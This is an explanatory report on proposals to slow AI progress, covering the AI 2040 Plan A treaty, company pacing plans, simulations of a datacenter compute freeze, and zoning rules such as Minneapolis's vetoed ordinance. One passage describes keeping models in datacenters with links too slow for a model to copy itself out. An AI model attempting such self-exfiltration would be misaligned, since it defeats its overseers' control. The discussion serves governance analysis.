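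That last reply is hard to answer, and Bostrom's earlier work supports it. He argued in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction and if future people count morally. Another critic, Jan Kulveit, pointed out that people alive today also want things that a sum of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. Bostrom answered that people love their parents too, and that parents would benefit from an early launch. But a failed launch would kill the parents along with the children, so concern for parents doesn't simply offset concern for children.

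### AI 2040 and the agreement with China

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios, predicted in 2025 that the race between AI companies would end in extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Its *AI 2040* (July 2026), whose six authors include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a preferred alternative called Plan A. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. *AI 2040* recommends this plan but does not predict that it will happen.

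*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) describes how two governments could reach an agreement without trusting each other. The plan begins in the late 2020s, when AI has alarmed both governments enough for them to negotiate. As in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, inspectors track new chips from the factory and locate existing ones. They find an estimated 98.5% of the existing chips. Both countries then move the chips into licensed datacenters and let in each other's auditors. The monitoring devices would need another year or two of work.

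In the early 2030s, companies keep training better models under a ceiling on capabilities, which the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, they stop once the models match the most gifted humans. Researchers keep these systems in guarded datacenters with connections too slow for a model to copy itself out, and use vast numbers of them to work on alignment. Around 2040, if researchers are confident that the systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over dangerous matters such as nuclear weapons. The scenario then moves on to superintelligence almost immediately, though Alexander would let the aligned systems take until 2100 if they asked for more time.

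The plan slows research in several ways. The agreement bars companies from letting AI systems run AI research at full speed, and the public versions are meant to be bad at it. Companies must publish what they do in their training datacenters. According to Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo would have them disclose "everything but the model weights," the numbers that make up a finished model. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this openness the plan's main mechanism, because governments would decide what to forbid after seeing each other's work. If the agreement collapses, each country can destroy the computing hardware that the other has added since signing. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, mentions kill switches that the rival would control.

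Alexander also explains why the proposed delay isn't much longer than this. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A country that had hidden the missing 1.5% of chips might build something decisive with them in a little over a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually make inspections useless, as defenders of a conditional ban argue too. All three are reasons to use the time within a decade or two, and they count against the much longer delays that some supporters of a conditional ban have in mind.

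Plan A therefore needs a way to slow AI development for at least ten years, with limits that loosen gradually as researchers show that each new level of capability is safe. Restricting datacenters would suit it poorly, because Plan A mostly holds back algorithms and lets computing power grow. It would allow up to 100 billion H100 equivalents for ordinary use, tens of thousands of times the capacity of Colossus 2. It would also keep the chips in a limited number of large sites that inspectors can watch. A rule that pushed companies from big campuses into many smaller buildings would make inspection harder.

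One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion thread preferred the opposite choice, which he called Plan A*. Governments would let algorithms improve but severely restrict compute, which he guessed could by itself gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Anyone who agrees with him has a much better reason to oppose new datacenters. Another participant doubted that either approach would be enough, because researchers free to publish might find an algorithm so efficient that it needs no large datacenter. A third answered that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute. If so, restricting compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

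The agreement has attracted the most criticism. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for describing in detail how the two countries could destroy each other's chips but saying almost nothing about how they would settle a dispute before that. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to forbid it and Chinese regulators don't, so the president calls Xi Jinping and they threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban on condition that the United States adopts one too. The critic doubts that either country would give the other such power over its economy on those terms. In nuclear deterrence, radar shows when missiles are in the air, whereas experts might never agree on whether a rival's AI project had become dangerous.

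One of the scenario's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present race, and invited critics to propose something better. He may be right, but the arrangement can only help if governments agree to it. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* gives a reason to doubt that they would. Plan A attracts China with access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. An agreement that preserved a large American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspectors can't settle that dispute, because it is about relative power and would remain even if nobody cheated.

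Another objection in the critique is that China might not feel it needed an agreement. By the critique's estimate, American AI models are only about eight months ahead, and China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and much else. The plan's author replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want an agreement. This is true, but it means the plan depends on one side believing it is losing and the other being willing to give up its advantage.

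Plan A also raises privacy concerns, because nearly all computing would take place in monitored buildings, where governments could read most of what people asked their AI systems. The plan guarantees full privacy for only 100,000 H100 equivalents worldwide, less than a tenth of Colossus 2's computing capacity. The author replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, so it is unclear why the guarantee is so low.

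Semafor's *View* compared Plan A's story to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo partly conceded this, telling Axios that it was worth recommending what would actually be good even if the audience probably wouldn't listen. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, admits great uncertainty about the best strategy and asks others to work out rival plans in the same detail. Few rival plans describe what would happen year by year, so they may have some of the same gaps as Plan A, but in a form that is harder to see.

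### The AI companies' proposals

Pressure for a slowdown also came from inside frontier AI companies, where more than 1,300 employees asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, examined their argument in a report. It found evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but said much less is known about how far this would accelerate AI or how dangerous it would be. IFP still recommended some preparation, partly because a public backlash might otherwise produce badly reasoned measures such as broad bans. It suggested using the existing US dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

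Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but called for a slowdown in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) describes the legislation he wanted. Companies would have to assess their models' risks and admit outside testers, and evaluators would work inside the laboratories. The government could block training runs it considered too risky. After building a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

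The waiting period is the part most like a brake. It would last two or three months at each large step and end on a set date, so testers would have to find any serious problem before then. If they did, the government could use its separate power to block training. The rule targets the point where AI starts to speed up AI research. It would apply regardless of how many datacenters a company owns, and the company could keep building them during the wait.

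Anthropic also delayed some of its own work. It postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic stopped general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

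*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) gives a median estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about a twentieth of the delay. The effect is probably this small mainly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and no other company has to stop. The estimate comes from a model with many guesses in it, but a much larger figure would be surprising for the same two reasons. Delaying other AI projects would probably fall similarly short whenever researchers can do other useful work in the meantime. The AI Futures Project has also simulated an industry-wide freeze on computing power, which would leave companies fewer alternatives.

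David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, usually by making compliance too expensive for newcomers. Compulsory tests and resident evaluators would cost a small company proportionally more than Anthropic. But a wait that applies only to much stronger models would first delay the leading companies, including Anthropic. The plan could serve Anthropic's interests in some respects and still reduce the danger.

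On the day that Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal: companies would agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass a limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The pause at each limit would have no fixed length, lasting until somebody accepted the evidence of safety. If nobody ever did, it would become a permanent ban.

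OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure for such limits. It reflects how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next, and perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came. If a model gave the next two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity has some appeal because anyone with access to a model's probabilities can calculate it on any text, and because it tends to fall smoothly as companies train larger models on more data.

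Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity doesn't measure much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limiting it would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets a reward for succeeding. This training can make a model much better at writing software or planning a long project without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A company close to the limit could therefore stop improving its model's predictions and put its compute into reinforcement learning. It might even make the published probabilities worse on purpose. Kaplan's objection is serious because the skills perplexity doesn't measure include those that would let AI take over AI research. A limit might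 work better if it combined perplexity with tests of such skills, though companies would then have to agree on the tests as well.

### A cap on new gigawatts

In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, the venture capitalist Albert Wenger proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of additional datacenters each may build. He argues that AI systems which improve themselves will need enormous new capacity, so even a crude cap would delay superintelligence considerably. He wrote shortly after signing the Statement on Superintelligence and hoped that Xi's visit to the United States in September 2026 would lead to an agreement.

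Wenger models enforcement on nuclear inspections. Countries would declare their large datacenters, and an international body would track processors and memory chips, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does nuclear material, and send inspectors at short notice. He thinks this would be easier than nuclear inspection because a gigawatt datacenter is much harder to hide than a uranium enrichment plant. He is probably right about the largest sites. But his claim that the nuclear system has held for more than fifty years is too generous, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

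He also thinks AI companies would gain from a cap. Their customers are years behind in using what current models can do, yet each company keeps spending because it would lose out if it stopped alone. An agreement that applied to all of them would let revenue catch up with spending. Wenger admits share prices would probably fall but prefers a fall now to a worse one after more borrowing. The argument works only if the companies are wrong about how valuable the next models will be. A company that thinks it will reach superintelligence first would expect to lose more from the cap than it saved.

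A cap on power would only loosely limit compute. Epoch AI's doubling times for the largest sites imply that compute per watt has grown by roughly 40% a year. Companies could keep much of that growth under a fixed power limit by replacing old chips with new ones. The chip accounts in Wenger's plan would reveal the replacements but wouldn't prevent them unless the agreement also limited chips. He would also let other countries build more datacenter capacity to serve their own populations, and American or Chinese companies might rent it.

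The cap has one large advantage over local restrictions: neither country would have to slow down while the other continued. A zoning rule in American cities would restrict American construction but not Chinese construction. Wenger doesn't say how long the cap should last or what should end it. People who want superintelligence never to exist could support the cap and hope it stayed in force, but those who want to wait would need the treaty to specify which evidence of safety allows more gigawatts, and both governments would have to accept the same evidence.

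## How far a freeze on new datacenters would slow AI

Limits on datacenters can slow AI only to the extent that AI progress depends on new compute. One member of the LessWrong forum guessed that without growth in compute, AI would progress at about a quarter of its current speed. A developer of the AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's forecasting simulation, estimated the effect on the forum in 2026, just after Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to halt the construction of AI datacenters. In the simulation, a freeze that starts early slowed AI by almost the same amount as the member had guessed, and one that starts late slowed it much less.

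### The AI Futures Model's freeze runs

The simulation, introduced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), predicts when AI will reach milestones including superintelligence and full automation of coding. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), coding is fully automated when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

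The developer used Daniel Kokotajlo's settings and stopped all growth in the compute that goes into experiments and training runs:

| Growth in compute | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | 2030 | 2031 |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | After 2044 |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 2035 |

With the early freeze, automated coding arrives about twelve years after the start of 2027 instead of about three, so progress is roughly four times slower. The late freeze delays automated coding by only about a year, but it lengthens the step from automated coding to superintelligence from 16 months to four years.

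### Why an early freeze does more than a late one

AI companies improve their training methods mostly by trying out ideas on real models, and every trial needs chips. The forecasters estimated from interviews and surveys that ten times as much compute for experiments gives about 2.5 times as much research effort, so multiplying the compute by x multiplies the effort by about x^0.4. Effort grows more slowly than compute, presumably because people still have to think of the ideas and interpret the results.

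When the developer ran the simulation, compute for experiments was growing about threefold a year, and the forecasters expected this to slow to twofold by 2030. By the same rule, that growth alone raises research effort by a factor of 1.3 to 1.55 a year. The number of human researchers and engineers was roughly doubling each year. The developer assumed that a hundred times as many people would give only about three times the effort, so hiring raises effort by a factor of 1.1 to 1.2 a year. With middle values of 1.4 for compute and 1.15 for hiring, a freeze would remove ln 1.4 / (ln 1.4 + ln 1.15), or about 70%, of the growth in research effort.

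The effect is gradual because a freeze stops growth but leaves existing machines running. At first, researchers can run as many experiments as before, and software improves at nearly the old rate. Software progress then slows because each improvement takes more effort than the last, while research effort grows much more slowly than before the freeze. The developer estimated that software would improve at about half its normal rate on average over the first twelve years. Training runs would stop getting larger immediately, which would end the other main source of progress. If each source normally contributes half, overall progress over those years would average a quarter of its normal rate (½ × ½ + ½ × 0).

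By 2029, companies would have had two more years of growth and four to nine times as much compute for experiments. Automated coding would also be only about 14 months away, too soon for the slowdown in software to matter much.

This arithmetic leaves out AI's own contribution to research. As AI does more of the coding, labor becomes more plentiful and a shortage of compute might matter less. But additional programmers, human or AI, eventually have to wait for experiments to finish, and in the simulation extra coding labor alone can never raise research effort more than 15-fold. The developer thought these two effects might roughly cancel. The figure of 2.5 is a bigger weakness because it comes from people's opinions about what would happen with more or less compute. Another forum member guessed that even stopping all processor production worldwide would multiply the time left by only 1.3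 to 3.

The simulation also freezes compute, which a ban on new datacenters would not do. Companies could replace old chips, as under Wenger's cap, or move chips from serving customers to research, so compute for research would keep growing for a while.

### How the forecasts have changed

The forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo (2026) explained that AI agents had improved at coding faster than the forecasters expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again in August.

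The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Their main evidence was a report by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, whose staff had studied Anthropic from the inside. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the simulation had put the chance of AI having so large an effect by November 2026 at less than 4%.

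If the new dates are right, a freeze at the start of 2027 would come late. It would begin within about a year of when AI could take over research, much as the 2029 freeze begins 14 months before automated coding. The third row of the table is then a better guide than the second, and it implies that the freeze would delay automated coding by about one year and superintelligence by three or four.

Even those figures are uncertain, because the simulation gave such a low probability to what METR later found. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. If the simulation underestimates what AI labor adds to research, it probably also overestimates how much a freeze on compute would slow AI. The new dates might also be too early, in which case there would be more time left and a freeze in 2027 would again have a larger effect. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's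 No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### Slower compute growth and the length of tasks

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a simpler model to study what happens if compute growth slows but doesn't stop. It measures AI by METR's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. GPT-4's time horizon is about four minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew exponentially.

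In the model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A. Researchers improve the algorithms by using experimental compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues then show that if Y and total compute both grow at constant rates, as they had been doing, the growth rate of Y is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate also halves Y's.

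One projection uses OpenAI's own spending plans, under which its compute would grow at about the usual rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them would happen after compute growth slows.

To check their model, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The training method is nearly the same within each family, so differences in ability should come from compute. The time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, although the gains leveled off a little for the largest models. This supports the claim that bigger training runs make better models, but it can't show that researchers with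 fewer chips would find fewer improvements, because the method did not change within a family. The historical data can't show this either, because compute, staff and money all grew together, and their effects on algorithms can't be separated. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers to the model as a second input, and halving compute growth then cuts time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

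They also assume that compute, not labor, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers keep improving AI without more hardware. The assumption was easier to accept in 2025 than after METR's report on Anthropic. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic had the analysis of several bottlenecks redacted. But Anthropic was acquiring more compute during the same period, so the report doesn't show that progress could accelerate without more compute.

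The proportional rule shouldn't be applied to a complete freeze, where it would eventually give no progress at all. It leaves out the transition between growth rates, which matters little while compute is growing fast but lasts for years when E is fixed. The equation for A then implies that a growth rate g falls to g/(1 + βgt) after t years. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have been improving about 3.5-fold a year. If β is 1, which is only a guess, a freeze would lower that to 1.75-fold a year after one year and 1.4-fold after two. In the AI Futures Model, software progress also slows but doesn't stop.

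The time horizon is a disputed measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities used in AI research are becoming harder to measure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data inside OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, and that the gap is growing. If so, the forecast dates may be too early with or without a slowdown. The estimated delay would change less, provided that compute helps with real work about as much as with benchmarks.

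### Delays that come without any new rule

Growth in compute may slow even without a freeze. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* defines lead time as the period between planning a new AI model and deploying it. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once but waits about half a year for a large purchase. A datacenter takes one to two years to build, a very large one with its own power plant two to three, and a cutting-edge chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's best guess is that lead time grows by about a year with every tenfold increase in compute.

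Longer lead times slow growth because investors don't want to risk hundreds of billions of dollars at once. They pay for one expansion, see how much the resulting AI products earn, and then decide on the next. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expects a single company to have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2035, instead of around 2030 on the earlier trend. So some of the delay that people might credit to a zoning rule could happen without it.

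The estimate depends on investors waiting for results, and Epoch AI's figures for new capacity show little sign of that yet. Epoch AI also warns that lead times can shrink, as when xAI finished its first Colossus datacenter in 122 days. Training runs could also keep growing when construction slows. Epoch AI thought companies could keep enlarging them fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a bigger share of their chips.

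### A delay instead of a freeze

A zoning rule that makes approval slower or harder would mostly delay datacenters. Suppose that compute grows 2.5-fold a year and that a new rule adds twelve months to every new site. Sites already under construction open on time, so the table counts from the date when the first delayed site would otherwise have opened, and sets compute on that date to 1:

| Years | No rule | Twelve-month delay | Freeze |
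|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 6.3 | 1 |
| 4 | 39 | 15.6 | 1 |

The delay removes one year of growth, only once. After that, companies' compute grows 2.5-fold a year as before, but stays at 40% of what it would otherwise have been. Under a freeze, the shortfall gets larger every year, so the freeze runs would greatly exaggerate the effect a slower permit process could have.

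Twelve months is also close to the upper limit on the delay, because companies can apply earlier, build faster or pack more chips into the sites they have. AI progress should be delayed less than compute, since software research continues. Under the forecasters' rule for experiments, a company with 40% as much compute still has about 70% as much research effort.

The delay could repeat if investors waited for the results of each tenfold expansion in compute before starting the next, as Epoch AI describes. When compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold expansion takes about 2.5 years. If the rule added a year to each expansion, it would take 3.5 years, and growth would fall to about 1.9-fold a year. But companies now build many campuses at once and can seek permits before they have the money, so a single delay of up to a year seems the better estimate.

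No zoning rule would reach every site. If it delays only a share s of new capacity, total compute is lower by a fraction 0.6s, and the curve shifts by

12 × −ln(1 − 0.6s) / ln 2.5 months.

Suppose the rule applies in places that would have received 60% of the world's new capacity, and a third of those projects are exempt because they already have approval or are too small. Then s is 40% and the shift is about 3.6 months. If s is 10%, the shift is 25 days, and for a single county with 1% of new capacity it is two or three days. Companies can reduce s by moving projects to places without the rule. They can also use their remaining chips for frontier research first and make other customers wait, so frontier AI may be delayed by less than these figures.

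A nationwide American rule would cover a much larger share, because the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI compute, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If American compute stopped growing and China's grew 2.5-fold a year, China would need about three years to catch up, and a chip shortage might make it take longer. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. An American slowdown would therefore also slow Chinese companies, which would have less to copy. Limits on American compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

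### Objections and replies

Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* calls a moratorium a "double-bank shot" because the government would regulate buildings to limit compute, and limit compute to hold back what AI can do. Most objections concern the second step. The most common is that software progress would continue. Both forecasting models include continued software progress, but they differ from the critics on how much of it depends on hardware. Some of it clearly does. Researchers at MIT found that replacing an older neural network design with a modern transformer made training 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A company limited to small experiments might reasonably have passed over such an idea. Under a freeze, however, companies could still run some very large experiments on their existing chips.

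An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum divides the technology that makes AI useful into six layers and argues that a datacenter moratorium would barely affect the top three. The first of these is the software that lets a language model work as an agent by giving it tools, files and a way to check its results. The second is the choice of information and instructions the model starts with, and the third is the redesign of websites, data and office work so that AI can use them easily. Programmers can improve all three with today's models, and coding agents show that the gains can be large.

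This is a good argument against expecting a freeze to protect jobs or stop AI from spreading through the economy. It is weaker for superintelligence, which would probably need better underlying models as well as better tools. Agents also use a lot of compute when they run for days or in large teams, so under a freeze a company would have to choose between running more agents and training new models.

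Critics also say scarcity would force researchers to be more efficient. 80,000 Hours credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with getting more out of fewer chips than its American rivals. One reply on LessWrong was that AI companies already choose the methods that give them the fastest progress with the chips they have. With fewer chips, they would try harder to save compute but would probably still progress more slowly.

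However, the comparison with China gives the critics some support. China is about three years behind in compute but only about half a year behind in models, or a little over a year if it couldn't learn from American models. National totals exaggerate the compute gap, because America's chips are divided among several companies and their customers. Even so, compute may matter less than Whitfill and colleagues assume.

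A freeze could also push money and talent out of language models and into another approach that would reach superintelligence sooner, but most other approaches would need large numbers of the same chips. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* predicts that the money would go into research on existing machines, or into power supplies that companies could use once construction resumed.

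Those power supplies would add to the compute overhang that Bostrom warns about. Suppose a freeze lasts three years and software improves at half its former pace, or about 1.9-fold a year. By the end, each existing chip would do the work of about 6.5 chips at the start of the freeze, and compute would have fallen about 16-fold behind its old trend. If companies then made up most of that difference within a year or two, they would build much more capable models in quick succession, and safety researchers would have less time to study each one.

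The size of the jump would depend on how fast companies could build. Chipmakers without customers would be unlikely to keep producing at full speed, and lead times would prevent compute from returning to trend immediately. Even if it eventually did, superintelligence would usually still arrive later than without the freeze. A jump is most worrying after a long moratorium with a fixed end date, and a government could reduce the risk by lifting the limits in stages. A zoning rule that only delays sites would create little overhang, because construction would continue throughout.

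A permanent freeze on new datacenters would avoid the sudden growth in hardware that would follow the end of a temporary one, but software would still gradually improve. The freeze might delay superintelligence by years or decades, so people who want it never to exist would also need limits on research or on the use of existing chips.

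## Requiring datacenters to share their sites with homes and shops

A city could delay large datacenters by requiring them to share space with homes, shops and offices. AI companies usually look for cheap, open land with plenty of power and few neighbors. Stargate Abilene, for example, is away from population centers, according to R&D World. The mixed-use requirement is an informal suggestion with no known author or agreed wording, and it could mean at least three things that would affect datacenters very differently.

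### Three versions of the rule

Under a district rule, datacenters could be built only in districts zoned for mixed use, but they would not have to contain homes themselves. Existing mixed-use districts are mostly central and already full of buildings, so few if any have room for an 875-acre campus. A council could get around this by creating a new mixed-use district on farmland at a developer's request. The rule slows construction only if it also closes industrial land to datacenters. If it merely added mixed-use districts to the industrial land developers can already use, it could even help them. *Stopping Data Centers in Minneapolis*, a newsletter from a city council member, complained of something similar when the mayor's staff proposed letting owners in several mixed-use districts apply to build datacenters.

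Under a project rule, each datacenter development would have to include homes and shops. The council would choose their share, perhaps half the floor area, and decide whether the homes must be in the same building as the servers or only on the same site. Zoning codes can already impose the stricter requirement. For example, one code reproduced by Zoneomics, a zoning database, permits some uses only in a mixed-use building. Kansas City adopted a similar but weaker rule in January 2026. According to KCUR's *Kansas City just changed its zoning* (2026), smaller datacenters there may fill no more than half of a building's ground floor near the street, so that the sidewalk stays lively.

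A standards rule would require datacenters to meet a residential area's limits on noise, air pollution and height wherever they were built, but wouldn't require homes on the site. Fort Worth is considering a similar framework, though its limits may not be as strict. Chernicoff (2026), in *Fort Worth's Data Center Test*, describes proposed requirements for setbacks, noise and cooling that would let officials measure how well a datacenter fits its surroundings.

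### Whether companies would simply pay

The closest published discussion of the idea is a brief exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *NIMBYism as an AI governance tool?*, freedomandutility (2024) asked whether anyone had studied using NIMBYism ("not in my backyard", residents' opposition to construction near their homes) to restrict the number of datacenters. One commenter thought the idea rather silly, arguing that AI companies have so much money that stricter land-use rules would only make them pay more, and compared it to using zoning to make Elon Musk homeless. The commenter added that just about any large building can house a datacenter, and that companies can go elsewhere because location matters less for servers than for housing. Another commenter was more sympathetic and suggested that people who want to slow AI could learn from NIMBY campaigns, for instance by recruiting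 powerful older people as advocates.

The comparison with Musk is fair for anything that a company can buy, but a company can't overturn a council's refusal to rezone land just by offering to pay more for the land. It has to change the council's mind or go to court, and well-funded companies have done so. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted 4–1 against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for a Stargate campus. The developer sued, and the settlement let it build on 250 acres on terms that included $14 million for farmland preservation, community investment and fire services, according to the AI Now Institute. The campus should eventually draw 1.4 GW. At the typical Epoch AI figure of $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, it would cost about $42 billion, so the $14 million was about 0.03% of the cost. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) dates the start of construction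 to the last quarter of 2025, less than four months after the refusal.

Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) finds that local campaigns in the United States seem to succeed mostly against speculative projects that might never have gone ahead anyway, while advanced projects with plenty of capital overcome them. If so, the number of refusals exaggerates how much computing power they prevent. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) cites an estimate from the tracking group Data Center Watch that local resistance blocked or delayed $64 billion of datacenter projects between May 2024 and March 2025. This figure may also overstate the effect, because it includes projects that were only delayed, and some of the blocked ones probably reappeared elsewhere.

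The claim that any large building can house a datacenter is less convincing for frontier AI. Colossus 1 occupies a former appliance factory, but its developers still had to bring in huge amounts of power and put the cooling equipment outdoors. A company can't do that at an ordinary warehouse without attracting attention or needing new permits.

### Cost, time, refusals and size

A mixed-use rule could hold back a datacenter by raising its cost, delaying it, giving neighbors a chance to stop it, or forcing it to be smaller.

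The extra cost comes from building homes, buying better-located land and installing quieter equipment, and AI companies can usually absorb it. They already spend money to save time, for instance by building their own gas plants. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will use on-site gas to avoid long queues for a grid connection, and Epoch AI expects such choices to save time but raise costs.

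Developers can cover extra expenses more easily than they can make up lost time. A project with homes, shops and servers needs more designs and permits than a plain datacenter, and it may need a partner who knows how to build and sell apartments. The campuses that Epoch AI studied in 2025 took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, so an extra year of approvals would double the time for the fastest builder and add more than a quarter for the slowest. Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, argues that such friction hurts the AI industry because investors keep supplying money only while progress looks fast and inevitable. He may be right about some investors, but companies with large profits from other businesses depend much less on giving that impression.

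Local officials can refuse a datacenter once it loses its by-right status. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more datacenters than anywhere else in the world, ended by-right approval in March 2025, and Kansas City did the same in most districts in January 2026. *The Great Zoning Crackdown on Data Centers* (Britschgi 2026) cites an investigation by the news site Heatmap, which found that the number of proposals that local officials rejected or developers dropped under local opposition quadrupled in 2025. A mixed-use rule would add to these rejections and withdrawals if it required a vote on every project. It would also place more datacenters near people who could object to them.

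On November 12, 2026, the Minneapolis city council voted 7–6 for an ordinance that resembles a strict project rule. According to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council approves regulations for data centers*, a new datacenter would have to go into an existing building and could not be the building's primary use. According to McLaughlin's *Limits on size, location of data centers in Minneapolis narrowly approved*, the servers and their equipment would also have to be above the second floor and at least 100 feet from any adjoining residential space. The council would vote separately on each site.

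Developers could apparently accept most of this except the vote. Adam Duininck, who heads a downtown business association, had worked with the council on the limits on size and location. FOX 9's *Minneapolis Downtown Council CEO calls for veto of data center ordinance* reports that he called the added vote "a total non-starter" because every developer would have to plan for extra time and risk. Mayor Jacob Frey then vetoed the ordinance, calling it "a de facto ban." He objected to the site-by-site approvals and to changes in the underlying zoning, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis data center ordinance vetoed by mayor*. The veto stood, and the City of Minneapolis expects its council to consider a replacement on December 17.

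The Minneapolis ordinance would also have limited the space for servers and their equipment to 150,000 square feet. Abilene's eight buildings are about 485,000 square feet each, but floor area is a poor measure of computing power. At Abilene's average density of about 210 watts of IT power per square foot, 150,000 square feet would hold 32 MW. If a company instead installed modern 100-kilowatt racks and allowed 50 square feet for each, including aisles and indoor cooling, the same space would hold 3,000 racks and 300 MW, more than a third of Abilene's IT power. The building could not easily power or cool that many racks, and each weighs about 1.4 tonnes, which few office floors could carry without reinforcement. A council that wants to limit computing power should therefore set the limit in megawatts.

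### Living beside a gigawatt of servers

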